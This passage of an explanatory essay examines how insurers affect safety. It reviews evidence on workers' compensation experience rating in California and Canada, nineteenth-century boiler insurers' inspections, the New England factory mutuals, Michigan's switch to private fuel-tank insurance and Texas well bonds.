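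The response also varied with employer size. Over the three years, claim frequency fell by an average of 8% at medium-sized employers, 5% at large ones and 2% at small ones. The estimates for small employers were not statistically significant in any year. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small firms lack the resources to improve safety quickly. Many large firms have high-deductible policies, so they already pay for most of their claims directly.

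### British Columbia and Ontario

In most Canadian provinces, a public board is the only workers' compensation insurer, so it can change the premiums of thousands of firms at once. British Columbia's board had applied experience rating only to logging, construction, forest products and metal mining. Starting in 1986, it extended the system over two years to every employer required to carry the insurance, however small. A firm's own claims could now raise or lower its premium by up to a third, so a base rate of $3 per $100 of payroll could become anything from $2 to $4.

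Campolieti and colleagues followed 4,293 firms with at least five workers, none of them previously experience-rated, from 1983 to 1992. Total claims fell by 8.1% after experience rating began. Claims for medical care alone fell by 8.3%, and claims for short-term disability by 8.5%. But claims for long-term disability, such as an amputated limb or a permanently damaged back, rose by 33.3%.

The number of claims fell, but their total cost may not have, because long-term claims, which are rare but expensive, increased. Based on the study's averages, the fall in minor claims would have saved about 10,300 Canadian dollars a year per 1,000 workers. The extra long-term claims, fewer than one a year per 1,000 workers, would have cost about 12,900 dollars.

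These figures come from data grouped by industry. Using data on individual firms, Campolieti and colleagues found a much larger fall in total claims, 21.4%. They trust the lower, industry-level figure more because the board did not record each firm's employment and had to estimate it from average wages in the industry. All but 412 of the firms entered the scheme in the same year, leaving no comparable unrated group, so the results depend on statistical controls for unemployment, wages, benefits and payroll. If something outside these controls reduced claims in British Columbia in 1987, the estimates would include its effect.

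Ontario's main plan worked differently until a new system replaced it in 2020. Each firm first paid the average rate for its industry. At the end of the year, the board gave it a rebate or a surcharge equal to

rating factor × (actual claim costs − expected claim costs).

A firm with a rating factor of 40% whose claims cost $50,000 more than expected would owe another $20,000. Firms that paid more in premiums had higher factors. From 1998 to 2003, the factor ranged from 25% to 90%. In 2004 the board raised it for all firms, to between 40% and 100%.

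*Analysis of the experience-rating program in Ontario, Canada* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) compared firms with high and low experience-rating factors between 1998 and 2007. A 10% higher factor was associated with 1.4% fewer lost-time claims and 3.7% fewer days on benefits, but there was no significant difference in the total number of claims. The factor depended on a firm's premiums, so the study partly compares large firms with small ones.

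Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, studied the effects of the 2004 increase on 21,558 firms. All seven of their measures fell after the change, including total claims, permanent impairments and sudden injuries, but the researchers note that the falls follow long-term trends. The board had raised the factor for every firm at once, leaving no unaffected group with which to separate the policy's effect from the trend. Without that comparison, the results are weaker evidence than a sample this large would normally provide.

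Emile Tompa, an economist at Toronto's Institute for Work & Health, led a study that compared 6,600 organisations in British Columbia with 13,000 in Ontario over five years. The institute described the results in *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C.* (2016). Ontario's year-end adjustments led to larger and faster falls in claims, but the falls lasted longer in British Columbia, where premiums reflect a longer record.

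Tompa saw advantages in both designs. An employer in British Columbia gains little from one good year, so it has less reason to suppress claim costs in the short term. But it may reject an expensive improvement that takes years to pay off. American plans are closer to British Columbia's because they set the premium in advance from several years of claims.

### Fewer injuries or fewer claims

The Californian and Canadian studies all rely on compensation claims, which an employer can reduce without making anyone safer. It can contest claims, pay for minor treatment itself, discourage workers from reporting injuries, or bring an injured person back on light duties the next morning so that the injury never becomes a lost-time claim. Trade unions and injured workers' groups have long made this objection to experience rating. Stanley (2014) recorded labour's complaint, during the Manitoba board's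 review of its rates, that the system encouraged employers to suppress claims and put too little emphasis on health and safety. Employers generally supported experience rating.

Employers have the strongest incentive to conceal small claims. If a $3,700 claim adds $12,000 to an employer's premiums, the employer saves $8,300 by paying the doctor and the lost wages itself. It would gain nothing by hiding a $500,000 claim, which it could not afford to pay. *2019 California Experience Rating Changes*, a flyer from the Workers' Compensation Insurance Rating Bureau of California (WCIRB), explains that the bureau disregards the first $250 of a claim so that employers have no reason to keep first-aid cases from their insurers.

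The Ontario data contain several signs of claims management. Firms whose rating factor was 10% higher had 4.4% more denied claims and 2.5% more claims for which the board had relieved the employer of some of the cost. They also had 3.4% more permanent impairments with no lost working time, which suggests that some employers kept seriously injured people at work. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating focuses on post-injury practices, IWH study suggests* (2012), these firms also had more claims reopened after the three years in which costs counted against the employer.

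Some of this may have helped workers. Tompa distinguishes primary prevention, which stops injuries from happening, from secondary prevention, which limits the harm that follows. A company that finds suitable work for someone with a sprained wrist may speed up the recovery, while one that puts the same person at a desk just to avoid a lost-time claim may slow it down. Both cases look the same in the data. Tompa told Canadian HR Reporter, in *Is experience rating hurting prevention efforts?*, that experience rating seemed to affect secondary prevention more than primary.

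British Columbia's rise in long-term disability claims is harder to explain as an improvement. The board counted only costs it paid within about 30 months, and it paid less than half of long-term disability costs in the first three years after an injury. An employer could therefore avoid much of the charge by using appeals to delay a pension award. Campolieti and colleagues think employers may have disputed serious claims that were hard to trace to the workplace, such as back injuries, and hidden some minor claims. They cite an Ontario study by Hyatt and Kralj in which experience-rated employers were more likely than others to appeal claims.

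| Type of claim | California: modification rises above 1.00 | British Columbia: rating introduced | Ontario: rating factor 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | −8% | −8.1% | No clear change |
| No lost working time | Not reported | −8.3% | +0.4% |
| Lost time or short-term disability | −11% | −8.5% | −1.4% |
| Permanent disability or impairment | Not reported | +33.3% | No clear change |
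| Deaths | Not reported | No clear change | Not reported |

*The California figures are for the third year after the increase. The sizes of the changes are not comparable between columns, because the changes in incentives differ.*

Other evidence shows that concealment happens, but not how much of it is due to experience rating. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating* summarises a study for British Columbia's board that found under-claiming of work injuries to be common. But workers may fail to claim for many reasons, including ignorance of the system and fear of losing their jobs, and some of these would exist under flat premiums. Injured Workers Online's *experience rating*, a page from an advocacy group, describes a similar report that Ontario's board commissioned in 2013, which found claim suppression to be real but impossible to quantify. The page also raises the concern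 that firms can protect their records by giving the most dangerous work to temporary staff.

Neuhauser and colleagues tested for concealment in their Californian data. If employers hide their cheapest claims, the remaining claims should cost more on average. Among the newly rated firms, the average cost per claim did not change, so they concluded that experience rating had made workplaces safer and had not merely reduced reporting. The test could miss concealment, though, if employers hid small claims and also shortened large ones by bringing people back to work early, because the two effects on the average would cancel out. In British Columbia, the average cost of a medical-only claim rose by 41 dollars, against a usual cost of about 83. This would happen if firms had stopped reporting the cheapest injuries, but also if they had kept people with somewhat worse injuries at work.

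Zhang and colleagues did not examine claim suppression closely, but they argue that it cannot explain much of their result, because lost-time claims fell further than minor ones and are harder to suppress. The Ontario pattern weakens this argument, because an employer can turn a lost-time claim into a medical-only claim by finding the worker something to do. But such reclassification does not change the total number of claims, which was unchanged in Ontario and fell by 8% in California. Reclassification therefore cannot explain all of the Californian result, though concealment of smaller injuries could explain part of it.

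Deaths would be better evidence, since an employer can hardly hide one. Moore and Viscusi's finding is valuable for this reason, though it concerns the level of benefits more directly than the way insurers set premiums. But deaths are too rare for most studies. British Columbia's firms had about one for every 18,000 workers a year, and Campolieti and colleagues' estimate was so imprecise that it was compatible with either a large fall or a large rise. The board also dated each death by the year it accepted the claim, which blurs the timing of deaths from industrial disease.

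Permanent impairments are more common than deaths and also fairly hard to hide. In the comparison of Ontario firms, they were no less common at firms with a higher rating factor. They fell after 2004, but so did all the other injury rates. The evidence that experience rating prevents injuries is therefore reasonably good for minor and moderate injuries, but much weaker for those that disable or kill.

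### What firms do about safety

None of these studies measured what firms spend on safety. The closest is the Quebec survey in *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices* (Thomason and Pozzebon, 2002), which covered about 450 firms in 1995. After allowing for firm size and injury risk, Thomason and Pozzebon found that employers responded to experience rating both by improving safety and by fighting claims. High-wage firms tended to put more emphasis on safety, and low-wage firms on claims management. They conclude that the two responses together appear to have reduced injury claims, but the survey does not show how much each contributed.

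Separating the two requires data on conduct as well as claims. Li and Zheng (2024), in *Experience Rating and Moral Hazard in Insurance Markets*, study a reform that raised the penalties for claims in Chinese car insurance. The reform reached different parts of the country at different times, so drivers it had not yet reached could serve as the comparison group that the Ontario data lacked. They examine its effects on risky driving and on drivers' decisions to claim after an accident separately. A similar study of workers' compensation would record machine guards, training hours and safety staff alongside claims.

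Two systematic reviews have graded the research on workers' compensation by the number, quality and consistency of the studies. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007) found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries. Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012), in *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*, gave the evidence the same grade after reviewing newer and generally better studies. Six studies linked the introduction of experience rating to fewer injuries, and seven linked stronger experience rating to fewer and less severe injuries. Mansfield, MacEachen and colleagues (2012), in *A critical review of literature on experience rating in workers' compensation systems*, objected that many studies drew large conclusions from proxy measures and relied on too simple a view of how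 people behave.

The 2007 review also graded the evidence on government enforcement, which allows a rough comparison between insurers and regulators. The evidence that inspections deter firms was limited to mixed. The evidence for citations and penalties was strong, but only for the firms that received them. Firms that only faced the possibility of a fine responded much less. The evidence for experience rating was stronger than for inspections but weaker than for citations and penalties. Unlike a fine, experience rating applies every year to every firm above the size threshold.

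## Insurers' inspection of steam boilers

A firm's past claims are a poor guide to its risk of a rare accident such as a boiler explosion, so nineteenth-century boiler insurers sent engineers to examine the boilers. American insurers eventually spent about half of their premium income on these inspections.

A boiler heats water in a closed metal vessel to make steam under pressure. If the metal tears, much of the hot water turns to steam at once and can throw the vessel through a wall. In *Mill Hands and Boilers*, Winpenny reconstructs a July 1867 explosion at a cotton mill in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. A three-ton boiler flew about 200 yards, and its twin tore into the mill. Six people died, including an eleven-year-old on his first day at work. The boiler was 17 months old and its maker had already patched it three times. The steam pressure was at least 100 pounds per square inch, although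 the superintendent had told an overseer not to exceed 75. The coroner's jury heard almost two weeks of testimony, including a theory about exploding gas, and declared the cause unknown.

### Inspection before insurance

The engineer William Fairbairn often gave evidence at inquests into such explosions, and thought that competent inspectors could prevent many of them. In January 1855 he and 271 steam users in Manchester formed what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. According to the historian Peter Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. They received a written report after each inspection, but the inspectors could only advise. Fairbairn also hoped that the association would leave the government no excuse to inspect boilers itself.

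If an inspected boiler burst, the association paid nothing, which put some owners off joining. The Steam Boiler Assurance Company, later called the Vulcan, opened in Manchester in 1859 and sold insurance together with inspection. Robert Longridge wrote its engineer's reports. He had been the association's first chief engineer, according to the bookseller Elton Engineering Books.

The association's committee objected that insurance would create moral hazard, making owners careless and causing more explosions. But customers preferred the insurers, and in 1864 the association gave in and began to accept financial liability for the boilers it had inspected. Bartrip calls this insurance in all but name. The association became part of an insurance company in 1932, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*.

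The first American boiler insurer was the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866. According to the company's own history, the idea came from a club of young businessmen, who reasoned that inspection would make boilers safer and that insurance would guarantee a good inspection. An insurer has reason to inspect carefully because it has to pay for the explosion if it overlooks a crack. The company has an obvious interest in describing its founders this way.

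Bartrip found that British steam users frequently took out a policy for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to obtain a cheap inspection. In 1895 James Bryce, the President of the Board of Trade, estimated in Parliament that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871 (Hansard). At that rate, the expected loss on a £100 policy was one shilling a year, while the Manchester association charged 30 shillings for its inspections. No insurer could recover such a cost through lower claims. Insurers with so little at stake sometimes did not carry out the inspection the customer was paying for.

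### From application to re-inspection

Hartford had about 2,500 boilers under its care by early 1869. Its report for that February, printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, shows how its inspections worked. When an owner wanted cover, an inspector examined the boiler from outside and, if possible, from inside, which required the owner to shut it down. The inspector looked for corrosion, cracks and scale (a mineral crust that stops water from cooling the metal). The inspector also struck the plates with a hammer to find thin places, and in one boiler that month the hammer went through.

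The inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers, 84 of them internally. They found 226 defects and classed 26 as dangerous. Twenty-two boilers had overloaded safety valves. A safety valve releases steam when the pressure gets too high, and an owner who wanted more power could hang extra weight on it to keep it shut.

Hartford then told the owner what to repair, and insured the boiler only once it was in good order. It condemned four boilers, which their owners were replacing. Inspectors returned at intervals once cover began, and also after a claim to find the cause. When a boiler plate ruptured in Providence that month, an inspector examined it at once and Hartford paid for the repair.

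An owner might not know that a boiler plate had corroded, and might put off the repair even after finding out. The insurer's inspection revealed the corrosion, and the insurer gave the owner a reason to act by withholding cover until the repair was made. The later visits mattered because a sound boiler could deteriorate within a year or two.

Hartford claimed that its inspections were better than the public ones. State and city laws required only a hydraulic test, in which an inspector pumps water into the boiler to see whether it withstands the pressure. This test does not reveal scale or internal corrosion. Hartford was selling an alternative, but independent experiments support its criticism. Winpenny describes how the engineer Robert Thurston blew up boilers and concluded by 1871 that one could explode at a lower pressure than it had withstood in the test.

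Some causes of explosions were much easier for a visiting inspector to find than others. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, classified 1,046 explosions, of which 649 had a known cause. About 60% of these came from corrosion and wear, faulty construction, neglected repairs or collapsed internal tubes, all of which an inspector had some chance of finding in advance. Most of the others came from too much pressure or too little water. An inspector could find a jammed valve or a broken gauge, but could not watch the person tending the fire every day. (Marten was chief engineer of a boiler insurer.)

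Inspectors could miss even the first kind of defect if the owner did not cooperate. Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that most clients disliked stopping production for an internal examination. The company then had to choose between ending the policy and inspecting only the outside of the boiler.

### What the premium paid for

Frank Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, from about 1916, explained the economics of boiler insurance to American actuaries. Inspection was the largest expense, at about half of premium income. Fitch reported that careful inspection lowered the loss ratio, and warned that an insurer trying to save much on inspection risked a rise in claims far larger than the saving. The paper contains no loss ratios to test this, but it includes Hartford's counts of the defects its inspectors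 found.

| Defects found in 1915 | All | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Scale stuck to the metal | 42,673 | 1,557 |
| Internal corrosion | 17,843 | 867 |
| Defective tubes or flues | 15,156 | 6,683 |
| Defective pressure gauges | 7,958 | 1,050 |
| Overloaded safety valves | 1,489 | 453 |
| All kinds, including those not listed | 178,992 | 22,077 |

Over ten years, the inspectors found about 1.69 million defects and judged 184,240 of them, or 11%, dangerous. These figures show how hard the inspectors worked, but not how many explosions they prevented. Winpenny notes that Hartford counted 365 boiler explosions in the whole United States in 1897. Boilers that Hartford did not inspect presumably had dangerous defects too, so most boilers with a dangerous defect would have run for another year without exploding. The share of defects that inspectors called dangerous rose from 9.6% in 1906 to 12.3%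 in 1915, though the inspectors may simply have become stricter.

Fitch's formula for a basic premium separates the cost of inspecting from the cost of paying claims:

G = (25N + L) + (2M + 0.10MN).

*G* is the yearly premium in dollars, *N* the number of boilers, and *M* the amount of cover in thousands of dollars. *L* adjusts for the district, because inspectors in the rural South or West spent more time and money travelling between boilers. The first bracket pays for inspection, commission and office expenses, and the second pays only for losses.

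A plant with two boilers and 20,000 dollars of cover, in a district where *L* is 10 dollars, would pay 60 dollars under the first bracket and 40 + 4 = 44 dollars under the second, for a total of 104 dollars. If the owner doubles the cover to 40,000 dollars, the second bracket rises to 88 dollars, but the first stays at 60 because the inspector still has the same two boilers to examine.

Suppose the inspections cost half of the original premium, or 52 dollars. The insurer recovers this in lower claims if the inspections reduce the yearly chance of a 20,000 dollar loss by at least 0.26 percentage points. With larger policies, a smaller reduction is enough. By Fitch's time some policies covered several hundred thousand dollars, including the owner's liability for deaths and injuries, so insurers had far more reason to inspect well than those that sold £100 policies in Manchester. Fitch thought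 that no one could calculate the chance of a catastrophe and that good inspection was the best protection against one.

The formula does not account for a boiler's condition, so an owner who replaces a thin plate pays the same basic premium as before, unlike the chemical plant whose premium fell by 1 million dollars when it installed a second shut-off system. Boiler insurers knew that some trades were riskier than others. Fitch mentions that sawmill boilers exploded unusually often, partly because their owners maintained them poorly. But the pressure on an individual owner to make a repair came mainly from the insurer's refusal to cover the boiler without it.

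Refusing to insure an unsafe boiler works only if the owner wants insurance. The chairman of National Boiler told the 1870 committee that the company had no power to condemn a boiler and could only decline to renew the policy. Some owners whose boilers it had rejected kept using them, sometimes with disastrous results.

### From insurers' standards to state law

Inspecting boilers in use could not make up for every fault in their construction. An insurer that examined thousands of boilers from many makers was well placed to see which designs failed, and in 1888 Hartford developed its own boiler standards. Brennan records in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* that the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted these standards the next year as its Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications.

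The manufacturers' association campaigned for state inspection laws in five different years between 1890 and 1896, and failed each time. Meier (1903), in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, blamed legislators' concern for the owners of portable boilers on farms and oil wells. Meier, who ran a boiler company, complained that the people who most needed inspection opposed it most fiercely.

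In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and brought down the building, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The state then set up a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting*, by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). During the investigation, a Hartford manager, C. E. Roberts, said that nobody had been careless and that the defect was impossible to discover, as quoted in J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). Roberts had reason to say so because he worked in the inspection business. If he was right, though, more inspections would not have prevented the explosion, and only a better method of building boilers could have.

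As president of ASME, Meier proposed a national boiler code in 1911. The committee that wrote it included insurance engineer William Boehm, two professors, a steel producer and two boiler manufacturers. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* recounts that some manufacturers objected to the limits on steam pressure and several railway managers wanted different inspection rules. ASME published the code in 1915, and most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote it into law. Insurers contributed one of the earliest sets of standards and a committee member, but manufacturers and engineers contributed at least as much.

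State officials founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors in 1919 so that states would apply the same rules and recognise the same inspectors. By 1924, 338 inspectors held its commissions. Many states let a commissioned inspector who works for an insurer carry out the inspection that the law requires. This saves the state the expense of a second visit. It also gives the insurer's findings more force, because an owner who dislikes an inspector's report can change insurers but must still satisfy the state.

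### Whether the inspections prevented explosions

British figures collected by Bartrip cover the first decades of boiler insurance.

| Period | Explosions per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–49 | 10 | 21 |
| 1850–59 | 25 | 49 |
| 1860–69 | 48 | 71 |
| 1881–85 | 38 | 33 |

Explosions nearly doubled in the decade after the first insurer opened, probably in part because there were more boilers and better records. By the early 1880s, deaths had fallen by more than half from the 1860s, even though the use of steam power kept growing. Explosions had fallen by only a fifth, which means that much of the drop in deaths came from each explosion killing fewer people.

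The insurers deserve only part of the credit for this. Hiller estimated that private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers in 1870, when Britain had between 100,000 and 200,000. If the inspected boilers had been as dangerous as the rest, even perfect inspection would have prevented less than a fifth of all explosions. Inspection may have spread later, but construction also improved. Manufacturers began replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel from 1865, and adopted drilled holes and machine riveting in the 1870s. Bartrip also mentions better medical care, more careful workers and managers, and an 1880 law that made employers liable for more injuries.

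Even the decline in risk is uncertain, because Bryce estimated in 1895 that one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same rate as in 1871. But his estimate relied on a guess about the number of boilers, and the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 had defined "boiler" broadly, so the later count probably included many minor accidents that nobody would have recorded before.

American totals also show no obvious benefit. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that Hartford counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people. Hartford's count for 1897 was more than twice as high. Without knowing how many boilers there were in each year, we cannot tell whether the average boiler had become safer or more dangerous.

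A comparison of insured with uninsured boilers would be more useful, but only if the two groups were otherwise alike. Bartrip describes the safety records of the inspected boilers as good, but gives no explosion rate, and cites testimony that the owners who paid for inspection were the ones who kept their plant in order anyway. Insurers also refused to cover bad boilers. If an insurer inspects 100 boilers and rejects the ten worst, and their owners go on using them, the insured boilers will have a better record than the uninsured ones even though the inspections prevented no explosions.

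Meier's figures for American towns and countryside have the same weakness. Between 1886 and 1896, cities and towns had 157 reported boiler explosions and country districts had 1,985, although the towns had much more steam power in total. Large urban factories were cheaper for insurers to inspect, but they probably also had better-trained engineers and newer equipment than a sawmill or a farm, and some cities inspected boilers themselves. The figures therefore don't show how much of the gap insurers caused.

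Boilers could become safer without insurers. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated that explosions on western American steamboats fell from an average of about 4.4 for every 100 million person-miles travelled by passengers and crew in 1825–29 to 0.9 in 1847–51. Hartford did not yet exist, and they found that the first federal safety law, passed in 1838, had made no real difference. They attribute the decline to better pumps and gauges, growing knowledge of steam, and changes in who owned the boats. A stricter federal law in 1852 brought a further sharp drop, to an average of about 0.2 in 1853–60.

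Private inspection may also have delayed public inspection. When a bill for government inspection came before Parliament in 1869, the insurers and the Manchester association opposed it, and directors of one insurer travelled to London to lobby members. The bill failed. In 1871 a select committee, whose chairman also sat on the association's committee, rejected compulsory inspection on the grounds that it would weaken owners' sense of responsibility. Bartrip concludes that the association almost certainly delayed government intervention. If public inspectors would have examined the four-fifths of boilers that private inspectors did not, the delay may have led to more deaths than private inspection prevented.

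The moral hazard that the Manchester committee feared was probably small, however. Injured workers in nineteenth-century Britain rarely won damages, so most owners had little liability for an insurer to take over. Owners still faced lost production, and sometimes risked their own lives. Inspection gave them information and a reason to make repairs, and the people who worked near the boilers benefited even where the policy covered only property. Insurance therefore probably made boilers safer on balance where insurers inspected them and owners made the requested repairs, though nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the effect.

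### Railway locomotives

American railways left most of their locomotive boilers uninsured. Fitch describes their accident record as extremely heavy, with explosions that wrecked engines, damaged track and neighbouring buildings, and killed many people. U.S. Congress (1911) barred interstate railways from using locomotives with unsafe boilers and created a corps of federal inspectors.

Federal locomotive inspection resembled an insurer's system in some ways. Railways had to inspect each boiler before every trip and once a month, and test it under water pressure once a year. Federal inspectors also checked locomotives themselves and could order a dangerous one out of service until the railway repaired it. They gave such orders for 2,027 of the 73,113 locomotives they examined in the year to June 1915, according to *The Safety-First Train*, a description of a travelling government exhibition.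 Railways were subject to these inspections whether or not they bought insurance.

In the first year of the law, failures of boilers and their fittings caused 856 serious accidents and 91 deaths. Three years later, accidents had fallen by 50%, injuries by 53%, and deaths to 13. These are the inspectors' own figures, and the exhibition was meant to advertise their work. But accidents fell in each of the three years, so one unusually bad starting year cannot explain the whole decline. The railways also could not have replaced their roughly 68,000 locomotives with better-built ones in so short a time. Fitch, who worked in a rival line of business, also noticed fewer explosions and thought the federal rules were probably responsible.

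*Running Out of Steam* (2007), a later study of locomotive inspection from 1912 to 1940, tested the inspectors' claims against published and unpublished data. It found that federal inspection sharply reduced defects through the 1920s, though at high cost, and that progress stalled after 1932. It attributed part of the improvement to fewer agency problems, which arise when employees do not act in their employer's interest. For example, a foreman under pressure to send a train out on time may ignore a leaking boiler that the railway's owners would want repaired. Most of the railways already bore their own boiler losses, but that alone had not made them careful enough.

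## Refusing cover, setting conditions and making insurance compulsory

Refusing cover is a serious threat only to a firm that cannot do business uninsured. British steam users, for example, could keep running a boiler that an insurer had rejected.

Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, describes insurers as gatekeepers wherever insurance is a legal or practical necessity. Most American states require drivers to carry liability insurance. Mortgage lenders require buyers to insure the house, and most people cannot buy a house without a loan. Lawyers, doctors and engineers find it hard to practise without professional liability cover. Customers can also make insurance a practical necessity for contractors by hiring only those who have it.

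Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy liability cover voluntarily, so Logue concludes that insurers cannot regulate them well unless the law makes cover compulsory. A factory owner, however, has a reason to buy property insurance even if the law doesn't require it, because the factory may burn down.

### The New England factory mutuals

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a woollen mill in Providence, Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had fitted fire doors and other safety features that few American mills had. The insurer refused. Rates were rising that year for all mill owners, whatever their record of losses, according to *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*, the Hagley museum's note on an old insurance map.

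Allen and other Rhode Island mill owners then founded the Manufacturers' Mutual Fire Insurance Company, a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. It admitted only mills with adequate fire protection and charged them less than other insurers did, according to the biographical sketch *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*. A single mutual could not survive the loss of an entire factory, so Allen founded a second in 1848 and helped start others around New England. The group became known as the Factory Mutuals, and their inspectors periodically visited the members' mills.

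According to *Our history*, published by FM, the successor to the mill mutuals, policyholders got back any premiums left at the end of the term. Suppose 100 similar mills each pay 1,000 dollars a year and fires cost the mutual 60,000. Ignoring expenses, each mill gets 400 dollars back. If one mill fits fire doors that save the mutual an average of 500 dollars a year, its refund rises by only 5 dollars.

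Refunds therefore gave members a shared interest in preventing fires, but gave each member very little reason to spend money on prevention. The admission rule gave them a much stronger reason. If ordinary insurers charged every mill 1,000 dollars with no refund, a mill that the mutual expelled for poor protection would lose 400 dollars a year. Members also had good reason to support a strict inspector, since they would pay for each other's fires.

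An insurer that admits only well-protected factories can require more protection as better equipment appears. The automatic sprinkler, a system of ceiling pipes that releases water when heat opens a valve, went on sale in 1874, and FM says the Factory Mutuals championed it. By 1900 they insured about $1 billion of property, according to Edward Atkinson (1900), the president of one of them. He considered fire prevention their main purpose and payment for losses incidental.

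FM also says that inspection and fire prevention led to dramatically fewer losses. This is the company's account of its own founders, and, as with insured boilers, part of the difference must come from turning away the worst risks. But membership probably changed some behaviour, because the mutual rewarded owners who fitted fire doors, whereas Allen's first insurer had given him nothing for his.

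### Underground fuel tanks in Michigan

Leaking fuel tanks at gas stations provide a better test, because the law required every tank owner to have cover and one state abruptly changed who supplied it. Most tanks installed before 1990 had a single wall of bare steel, which rusts underground. Cleaning up a small leak typically cost $60,000 to $100,000 in the early to mid-1990s, and a leak that reached the groundwater could force a town to close its wells. Many stations were small businesses that could not have paid to clean up a large leak.

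From 1988, federal rules required tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with $1 million of cover per accident. Station owners protested that private insurance was expensive and hard to find. Many states responded by setting up public funds that met the requirement. An owner typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever the tank's age or condition, and a tax on fuel paid for the rest.

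*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, which had nearly identical funds. By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

Private insurers charged according to risk. In 2004 the insurer Zurich asked 185 dollars a year for a new double-walled tank and 1,850 dollars for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An earlier leak added 10% to 20% to the price. In 1997, three insurers quoted between 825 and 1,350 dollars for a new three-tank system. For a 1975 system with no protection against rust, one asked 3,800 dollars, another 5,610, and the third refused cover.

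These differences were large enough to affect an owner's decisions. Yin and colleagues calculate that replacing three single-walled tanks after 25 years, instead of waiting another year, saves about 3,300 dollars in premiums, while waiting saves about 2,700 dollars in financing costs. A privately insured owner therefore saves money by replacing the tanks now, while an owner in a state fund saves money by waiting.

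The researchers used state records on about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003. They left out 1995, when the change took effect partway through the year.

| | Michigan | Illinois | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–94 | 6.51 | 5.23 | 3.62 |
| 1996–2003 | 2.56 | 2.82 | 1.84 |
| Change | −61% | −46% | −49% |

*Leaks reported each year per 100 facilities, including facilities that had closed.*

Leaks fell everywhere as owners replaced old tanks to meet stricter federal standards. But Michigan's rate fell more than Illinois's did, by an extra 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

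The estimate depends on the method of comparison. Michigan began with more leaks and older tanks, so it had more room to improve as the federal standards took effect. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as in Illinois, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 facilities instead of the actual 2.56. Private insurance would then still have had a large effect, preventing about 2,000 leaks, or about 1,600 with Indiana as the comparison.

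No more stations closed in Michigan than in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan were more prone to leaks. These closures accounted for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois, and stations that stayed open throughout accounted for the other half. Among the stations that stayed open, the leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. The number of tanks more than 20 years old at these stations stayed level in Michigan and rose by 31% in Illinois.

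Insurers also seem to have enforced federal standards before the government did. Existing tanks had until the end of 1998 to meet the standard on rust, and many stations in Illinois closed just after the deadline. Michigan had no such wave of closures, because most substandard stations there had already closed or upgraded. Even before the deadline, commercial insurers had often refused to cover tanks that did not meet the new standards. State funds nominally required compliance too, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the researchers that administrators were reluctant to withhold cleanup money.

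An owner with private insurance has a reason to hide a leak, because reporting it raises the premium. Yin and colleagues doubt that many owners did this. The safeguards against hiding a leak are much stronger than those against hiding a minor injury at work. Inspectors examine the ground when an owner removes a tank, buyers usually test a site before buying, and failing to report a suspected leak carries a penalty of $11,000 a day.

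A more serious weakness is that only one state changed its system. If something else reduced leaks in Michigan after 1995, the drop would look like an effect of insurance. Owners may also have hurried to test their tanks and report leaks while the fund was still paying, which would have raised the earlier figures. But Michigan had more leaks than Illinois in every year up to 1995, so a last-minute rush cannot explain the whole result. Nine more states had closed their funds by 2007, and the paper suggests repeating the study there.

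Like the studies of experience rating, this study compares two kinds of insurance, so it does not show how many leaks there would have been without insurance. A theoretical paper by Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argues that fines would not have made small stations careful enough, because they can escape a large fine by going bankrupt.

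### Bonds for Texas oil and gas wells

Oil and gas producers can escape their debts in the same way. A producer is supposed to plug a well with cement once pumping stops, but a small firm may go out of business first. The state is then left with an orphan well, which has no owner to pay for the plugging and can leak oil, methane or salty water.

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond. A bond is a promise by another company, called a surety, to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the producer fails to clean up. The surety can try to recover the money from the producer, but a bankrupt producer can repay little, so the surety has much the same reason as an insurer to be careful about whom it backs. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that premiums depend on a driller's finances and safety record.

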